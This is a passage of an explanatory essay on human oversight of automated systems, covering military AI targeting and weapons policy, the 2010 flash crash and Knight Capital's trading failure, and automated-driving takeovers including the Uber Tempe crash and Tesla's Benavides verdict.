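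RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence research institute, cautions that nobody can fully assess the reports, including +972's, without access to the IDF's systems. The figures of 20 seconds, 90 per cent and 37,000 all come from unnamed officers, and no independent body has publicly audited them. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately examined four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza, found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that their use risked violations of the laws of war. Its criticism of the data would still matter if analysts took as long as the IDF's procedures imply.

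### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

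This does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander may exercise judgement earlier, when deciding where, for how long and against what kind of target to use a weapon. The weapon must then complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. In the first section's terms, the directive accepts limits set in advance as a form of human judgement.

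It also requires those who authorise or operate the weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and developers to test the weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. The arrangement that killed Lieutenant White would have had trouble meeting this requirement, because an order to get ready also served as an order to fire.

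The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. It waives this review for several categories, including operator-supervised defences that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, in which many weapons arrive at once. The waiver applies only to systems that attack objects, not people. The Patriot's automatic mode appears to qualify when used against missiles. But the waiver depends on a system's intended target, and both aircraft in 2003 were destroyed because the computer misidentified something else as a missile.

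The directive applies only to weapons. It might therefore not cover an American equivalent of Lavender that only suggested people for analysts to consider, even if the analysts accepted nearly every suggestion.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving the word "appropriate" as unclear as it had been in 2012. Hawley had already seen a similar problem in American air defence systems. For about 20 years, he wrote, they had operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and developers considered it met if someone was sitting at the controls. The argument for the directive's flexible wording is that one level of control would not suit every weapon, since a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles and a drone searching for a vehicle give people different amounts of time. That is a good reason to avoid a universal approval rule, but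 it does not explain why the directive sets no minimum for particular kinds of weapon.

### Faster defence or a required decision

In missile defence, waiting for human approval can lead to deaths. If 20 missiles are due to land within two minutes and an operator needs 15 seconds to assess each, the operator can assess only eight. Requiring approval for every interception would either leave the other 12 unopposed or lead the operator to approve interceptions without assessing the missiles. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepted that such attacks require a high degree of automation, and he warned that operators who supervise too closely can also cause failures. A defensive system also fires at incoming objects, so the attacker largely determines when and where the system acts. Commanders can decide beforehand which areas to protect and which flight paths friendly aircraft will use.

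The Patriot's record supports this argument within limits. The system stopped Iraqi missiles and killed three coalition airmen, and nobody can say how many people the missiles would have killed. But narrower criteria, loaded identification codes or a safer route home might have saved the Tornado, and none of these would have slowed the defence against a ballistic missile. Safety therefore often depended more on good preparation than on giving up speed.

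The argument for requiring a human decision is much stronger when the target is a person and the decision does not have to be made within seconds. A computer can measure how closely someone resembles known militants, but whether a strike is lawful also depends on other facts about that individual and on whether the harm to everyone nearby would be excessive. The data may not include the facts needed to judge this, such as who is holding a phone tonight. If the judgment is wrong, the death cannot be reversed. It must also be possible to hold someone responsible for the killing, a concern behind both the idea of meaningful human control and the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons.

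B.'s comment about the grieving soldier is a serious reply, because people in a war can judge worse than software. But according to him and +972's other sources, people chose the training data, set the threshold and decided how many civilian deaths to accept. The software applied their choices more consistently and to far more people, so it would also have spread any distortion that grief caused in their judgement.

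A rule requiring a human decision does little unless it also specifies what the human must examine. According to +972, a person approved every target, but the approval had almost no value. A useful rule would require that approvers see the evidence behind a recommendation and have enough time to reject it. It would also require a record of how often they reject recommendations. If the IDF's procedures work as described, they meet the first of these conditions, and publishing the rejection rate would be one way to show it.

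### US policy and the UN talks in late 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report in June as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that a human in the loop currently initiates actions, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop rather than in it. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

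A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns the future. How much human oversight the statement implies depends on which decisions count as critical.

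A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. Basic terms were also in dispute over the summer. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the department's existing definitions rather than replacing them. The military was also reorganising around these weapons. On 14 October, Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each armed service would set up its own component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command.

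International rules have developed more slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. They did not settle whether the agreement would be legally binding. Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that people cannot use lawfully and regulating the rest. Others, including the United States in earlier rounds, have preferred to rely on existing law and voluntary standards.

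In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that set up further consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026. In mid-October 2026 the review conference was still a month away. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement that nearly all the others support.

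## Electronic trading: people set limits before the market opens

On a modern stock or futures exchange, computers send most orders and match buyers with sellers without anyone reading an individual order. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes trading in microseconds, or millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second, or 250,000 microseconds, to press a button when a light comes on. Volume is as large an obstacle as speed. In 2012 a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Reviewing them at one second each would have taken one person 46 days without a break.

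People therefore decide in advance how to handle whole classes of orders. Traders and programmers choose a strategy, including how much to trade and what should make the program speed up or stop. Risk managers cap the position a firm may hold. Exchanges set the conditions for pausing the market and the price bands outside which they will not carry out a trade. Once trading starts, people mainly decide whether to shut a program down, which puts them on the loop.

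### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) traces the fall to a large sale at a time when traders were nervous.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in price. The E-mini is a future whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, which the company made partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, had taken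 more than five hours.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, largely to one another. In 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading counted as volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. Other buyers were withdrawing, and standing orders to buy the E-mini shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.

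In the last half second of the fall, the price dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, losing the final six points in five milliseconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

Individual shares kept falling for longer. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to work out whether the data were correct and whether it was safe to resume. Some firms withdrew from the market. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

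The CFTC economist Andrei Kirilenko and his co-authors sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts into six groups to study how each behaved. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile when they responded to the selling. In their report, regulators did not accuse the fund company of breaking any rule. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London who had placed large sell orders that day without intending to complete them, and he pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders contributed is still disputed, and nobody has been held responsible for the crash as a whole.

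### How a pause gives people time

A trading pause lengthens the time until harm occurs, which is the right-hand side of the inequality in the first section. While an exchange is not matching orders, its prices cannot fall further, and people can use that time to understand what is happening and decide how to respond.

The CME's five-second pause was long enough for a trader already watching the screen to cancel or enter an order, but too short to find out why the market was falling. Many of the orders that arrived during the pause probably came from programs that their owners had set beforehand to buy at low prices, and the pause gave those orders time to accumulate. The recovery began immediately afterwards, which suggests that the pause helped, but one event is not enough to establish what the price would have done without it.

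The CME's current safeguards work in a similar way. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, a pause in a future also pauses the related options, which stay paused for a few seconds after the future resumes. During that time, customers can enter, change or cancel individual orders, but the exchange rejects mass quotes, the bulk price updates that professional trading firms send.

Pauses have to last minutes to give people time to investigate. After the crash, the *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" and a more standardised system of brief halts. US exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers, automatic halts introduced after the crash of 1987, but these required a fall of 10 per cent and so were not triggered on 6 May. Under the revised rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole stock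 market for 15 minutes, a further fall to 13 per cent stops it again for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes it for the day. Each share also has a moving price band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

Pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose holdings were not trading. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. Investors had apparently hurried to sell after the first pause because they expected a second one to close the market for the day.

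### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, explains how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning.

One of Knight's systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight was adding code to SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, which had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005 the firm had moved the code that counted completed shares. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop once it had filled an order, but Knight had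 not tested for this.

A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff did not generally read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

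After the opening, the eighth server began filling customers' orders and did not stop. Over about 45 minutes, that server and later others turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

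When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Several sources fed that account, so the employees could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, produced no automatic alerts and lagged when volume was high.

The technology team tried to find and fix the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

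Forty-five minutes was ample time for Knight's staff to disconnect SMARS. They noticed the fault long before they understood it, and Knight kept trading in the meantime. They could have stopped the losses without a diagnosis if they had had permission to disconnect first and investigate later. The SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, an employee could reasonably hesitate, because disconnecting SMARS would also have stopped genuine customer orders.

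An automatic limit would have been much faster than any employee. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped SMARS almost at once.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The order was against the company alone, not the technician or the chief executive. Knight merged with a competitor, GETCO, in July 2013.

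### The market access rule and the kill function

Knight broke a rule that had been in force for about a year. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 for brokers with market access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011) defines market access mainly as the ability to trade on an exchange as a member or subscriber. These brokers must have controls designed to block orders that appear erroneous or would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and must review the controls every year.

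The rule makes the broker responsible for the orders that reach the market, even when a customer's program generates them. With limited exceptions, the SEC requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the broker cannot rely on the customer's own checks alone. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but he did not notice that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, which shows that several people can sign off on a mistake without anyone examining the underlying system.

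In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function for emergencies, which can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does at any time. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. The firm is answerable, and this tracing also lets it establish responsibility internally.

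Cancelling unexecuted orders would have done little for Knight by itself, because SMARS kept sending new ones and the market filled them quickly. Another part of the regulation fits Knight's case better. It requires a firm's system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on. This ends losses from new trades even if staff are still confused about the cause, and leaves them to decide only whether to restart.

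The US rule has no equivalent clause, but the SEC treated Knight's lack of guidance on disconnection as a breach of the rule's general duty to manage risk.

### Regulators on AI agents in trading, 2025 and 2026

US regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI. The SEC proposed specific requirements for predictive software in 2023 and withdrew them in June 2025, according to Cahill Gordon & Reindel's *AI Compliance Considerations* (2025). FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, listed risks from AI agents in its oversight report for 2026, including agents that act without human approval, agents that exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and chains of reasoning too complicated to audit. FINRA discussed AI agents again in January 2026. In *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Sheppard Mullin interprets those comments as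 confirming that brokerage firms remain responsible for supervising what their AI does.

In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which gives guidance to firms and national authorities. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its price or timing, even when people intervene. A firm therefore cannot avoid the rules on algorithms by having an employee approve what the software proposes. Trading does not count as algorithmic if the computer only chooses where to send the order.

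On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, a US brokerage for individual investors, began letting customers connect AI agents to share-trading accounts. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* reports that Robinhood classifies the agents as third-party tools, that it does not control, supervise or audit them, and that customers accept all the risk of their trades. Robinhood does notify customers of every trade and lets them disconnect an agent at any time. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase instead relies on strict limits that users set on trade size and spending.

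On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and requested answers by 31 July. They also worried that agents trained on similar data could all make the same trades at once.

The market access rule appears to settle only part of the liability question. A broker must block an order that is obviously erroneous or exceeds the customer's credit limit, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. But an agent could lose a customer's savings through a series of ordinary trades that each pass both checks. Robinhood's notifications put the customer on the loop, but a customer who is asleep or at work cannot respond to them.

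### Failures that nobody foresaw

Critics can argue that limits set in advance catch only the failures people foresaw, and Knight provides good evidence for this. One of its controls kept orders within 9.5 per cent of the market price, but it did not apply to orders that customers had sent before the opening for the opening auction, which included all 212 that caused the damage. Even if it had applied, it would have checked only the price of an order, not whether Knight had already filled it.

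Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight limited that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a check of the test data to a list. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only a repeat of the same error, without considering whether it could block erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause.

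The SEC's criticism also contains the best answer to the objection. A cap on the firm's total exposure does not depend on the cause, so it would have stopped Power Peg even if nobody at Knight remembered that Power Peg existed. The people who set the cap need to know only how much the firm can afford to lose, whereas a check for leftover test data requires someone to have thought of that problem beforehand.

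Broad limits can still fail if they are too loose or too easy to dismiss. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. According to the British regulators who fined the bank in 2024, its controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The trader overrode a pop-up containing 711 warnings, and the rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Prices fell sharply, especially in the Nordic countries. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes ESMA's 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls as a response to that crash. A hard block at a much lower figure would have stopped the whole order without anyone having to anticipate the trader's particular typing mistake.

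The objection is stronger for harm that arises between firms. In 2010 the fund company's sale followed its own instructions, and the high-frequency traders kept their positions small. An exposure limit at any single firm might not have prevented the crash. AI agents that all sell the same share could cause a similar crash while each stays within its owner's limit. An exchange can see the combined effect in the price and pause trading, but only after the price has moved and only in its own market.

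## Automated driving: the human as fallback

A car that stops suddenly on a motorway creates a new danger, whereas an exchange can stop trading while people work out what has gone wrong. Designers of automated driving have therefore usually kept a person in the driving seat to take over. How well that works depends largely on what the person was doing beforehand.

### Watching the road or waiting for a request

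SAE International, a standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without waiting for a warning. Tesla's Autopilot is one example. At level 3, conditional automation, the car also monitors the road, but only under set conditions such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car signals.

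A level 2 driver is on the loop. A level 3 driver does not have to spot the danger but has to work out what the traffic is doing after a period of ignoring it, much like Bainbridge's operators called to a control room by an alarm. To allow for this, the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires the car to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins to stop by itself, except in an emergency or after a serious failure.

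### How long people take to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured takeover time from the request to take over, or from the event on the road, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They yielded 520 average times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. At 70 mph a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 620 metres in 19.79 seconds.

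Much of the spread comes from differences in urgency. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody needed to hurry. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when urgency was low. The overall figure therefore reflects both how fast people can respond and how fast they choose to respond.

Holding a phone or other device added about 1.3 seconds to takeover time in experiments that directly compared drivers with and without one. People were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the studies tested the same people more than once, so their averages probably understate how long a driver would take in a first emergency.

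The average takeover time also leaves out drivers who never respond. Suppose 20 drivers have six seconds to avoid an obstacle. Eighteen take over after three seconds, and the other two never do and crash. The reported average would be three seconds, half the time available, despite a crash rate of one in ten.

A quick response can also be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers under pressure reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reviews takeover performance alongside takeover time and the time available. Nearly all the studies in the 2019 analysis used simulators, where a crash can't injure anyone, and only five used real cars.

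Zhang and colleagues discuss two earlier reviews, one of which concluded that less than seven seconds was too little time for a fully distracted driver to take over, and the other that ten seconds seemed adequate. They declined to recommend a safe figure from their own data because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, including those who have fallen asleep.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

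The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal fault. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
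| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. The car is travelling at 44 mph. |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her. The system reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still. |
| 4.2 | The system reclassifies her as a vehicle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane. |
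| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The system reclassifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The system plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. It can no longer steer around her, and a one-second delay begins. |
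| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel. The car is travelling at 39 mph. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg. Vasquez brakes 0.7 seconds later. |

The changes of classification mattered because the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time its class changed. It predicted movement by combining those positions with a typical goal for the class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking across the road, as a series of new objects with no history. Uber's programmers had also not included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians who weren't at a crossing. The software could predict such a path only if it kept tracking someone as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

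Uber designed the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. It applied when avoiding a collision would take very hard or abrupt braking. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver could intervene, but the system gave no warning. If the danger remained, the car braked hard only when that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

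This left Vasquez as the main protection in the situations with the least time to react. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, while the shortest average takeover time in the research was 0.69 seconds, so only someone already watching the road could have done anything useful.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact. To stop completely, a driver who noticed her then had to be braking as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds. That is less than the 2.25 seconds drivers took on average in experiments on urgent takeovers, although the comparison is rough because many of those drivers were busy with another task.

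The car probably did not need to stop completely. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, with its own emergency braking starting 1.4 seconds before the impact. The car missed her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. On the night of the crash, Volvo's braking system was inactive because Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

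Vasquez had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the console, once for 26.5 seconds. Her streaming account was playing a television programme throughout. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet computer, but its data showed no activity. Her lawyers later said, according to Newsday (2023), that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

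### The findings on Uber and the criminal case

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the decline in monitoring that tends to follow when a system rarely fails. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

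Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera faced the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber therefore knew before the crash that some of its drivers were not watching the road.

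When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It had also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. The speed of these changes suggests that most of them were already practical before Herzberg died.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, Fortune (2019) reported. Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain why. She had taken the case because prosecutors in neighbouring Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driving seat could have seen, because the video of the collision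 probably did not show the scene accurately.

Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her without a second employee.

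After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted managers who had tolerated a dangerous staffing practice. In the Arizona case, only the safety driver, Vasquez, was convicted. Her case has become a standard example in debates about the moral crumple zone, the position of someone who is blamed for the failures of a system they had little power to control.

### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

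A civil jury in Florida divided the blame differently in a case involving an ordinary customer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light where the road ended at a junction, and struck a parked Chevrolet at about 60 mph. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

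McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial. They argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

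Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but the federal appeals court in Atlanta could still change the division of fault or the damages. The verdict does not bind other juries, and two California juries found in Tesla's favour in Autopilot cases in 2023. This verdict does show that a jury can hold a driver mainly at fault for looking away and still find that the manufacturer should have done more to prevent it.

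### Does agreeing to watch make a driver fully responsible?

At Vasquez's sentencing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. By the same argument, anyone who switches on driver assistance knowing they must supervise it has agreed to watch, and so is responsible for what happens when they don't.

The Tempe case gives this argument considerable support. Uber had trained Vasquez for three weeks, including practice with pedestrian dummies, and had told her not to use a phone. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The law journal article raises the question of whether anyone in her situation could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That is a fair question about the last second, but her job also included watching during the five seconds before it.

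Research on attention weakens the argument, because it shows how hard the job was. The vigilance studies Bainbridge cited had already suggested this. The NTSB reviewed later work on air traffic control, industrial monitoring and other fields, and found that people are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain. Uber's fleet had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

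Drivers may fail to intervene even when they are watching the road. In a test-track experiment that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. At the end, the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, and 21 drivers crashed into it while looking at it. Many had apparently expected the car to avoid it.

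Drivers can fairly be held to a promise to watch insofar as keeping it is within their choice. They can put the phone away, take breaks and refuse to drive when tired, but they cannot stay alert for hours by deciding to. Given the evidence, a driver who was looking ahead and reacted too late has a strong excuse, and one who was watching television has a much weaker one, although the NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. People with nothing to do look for something to do, which makes the decision to watch television easier to understand, but it is still a choice.

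Even a driver who is clearly at fault may not be the only one responsible. Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe. If all of them were on the road and each driver looked away 5 per cent of the time, on average two cars would have had nobody watching at any given moment. No individual driver could fix that. The company had months to do so, but it instead removed the second person from each car and relied on the driver alone, while its own software withheld braking.

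Sharing responsibility might make drivers less careful if they expect the company to pay. The Florida verdict is somewhat reassuring because McGee still bore two thirds of the fault, and drivers also don't want to crash. Making the driver solely responsible gives the company less reason to pay for better driver monitoring or emergency braking, which work even when a driver breaks a promise.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

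Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to avoid the problem by not requiring people in self-driving cars to keep watch. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

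Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and, while the system is driving, cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding or running a red light.

If the car drives dangerously, regulators can fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but the company does not simply take on the driver's criminal liability. The Act does make it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death or serious injury, and senior managers can be liable too. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and may then recover the money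 from whoever was at fault, so an injured person does not have to prove a defect in the software.

The user-in-charge must be licensed, sober and otherwise fit to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. They must also respond to a transition demand, the Act's term for a takeover request. Their immunity ends when they take control or when the time allowed for the transition runs out, whichever comes first. After that they are liable as an ordinary driver, even if they have not touched the wheel.

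The Act would not have helped McGee or Vasquez, because both had to monitor their cars constantly. Drivers in Britain who use level 2 assistance likewise remain fully liable under the ordinary law. But the Act prohibits marketing likely to make drivers believe that a car with such assistance can drive itself unsupervised, which is close to what Tesla was accused of in Florida.

A regulator who based the transition period for authorised cars on the 2.72-second average would expose many slower users to prosecution, including those who had been doing what the law allowed, such as watching a film. The Act requires the period to be long enough for the user to prepare to take control, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who never responds. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, so British courts have yet to decide how much time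 is enough.

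## Coding agents: from approving each action to automated review

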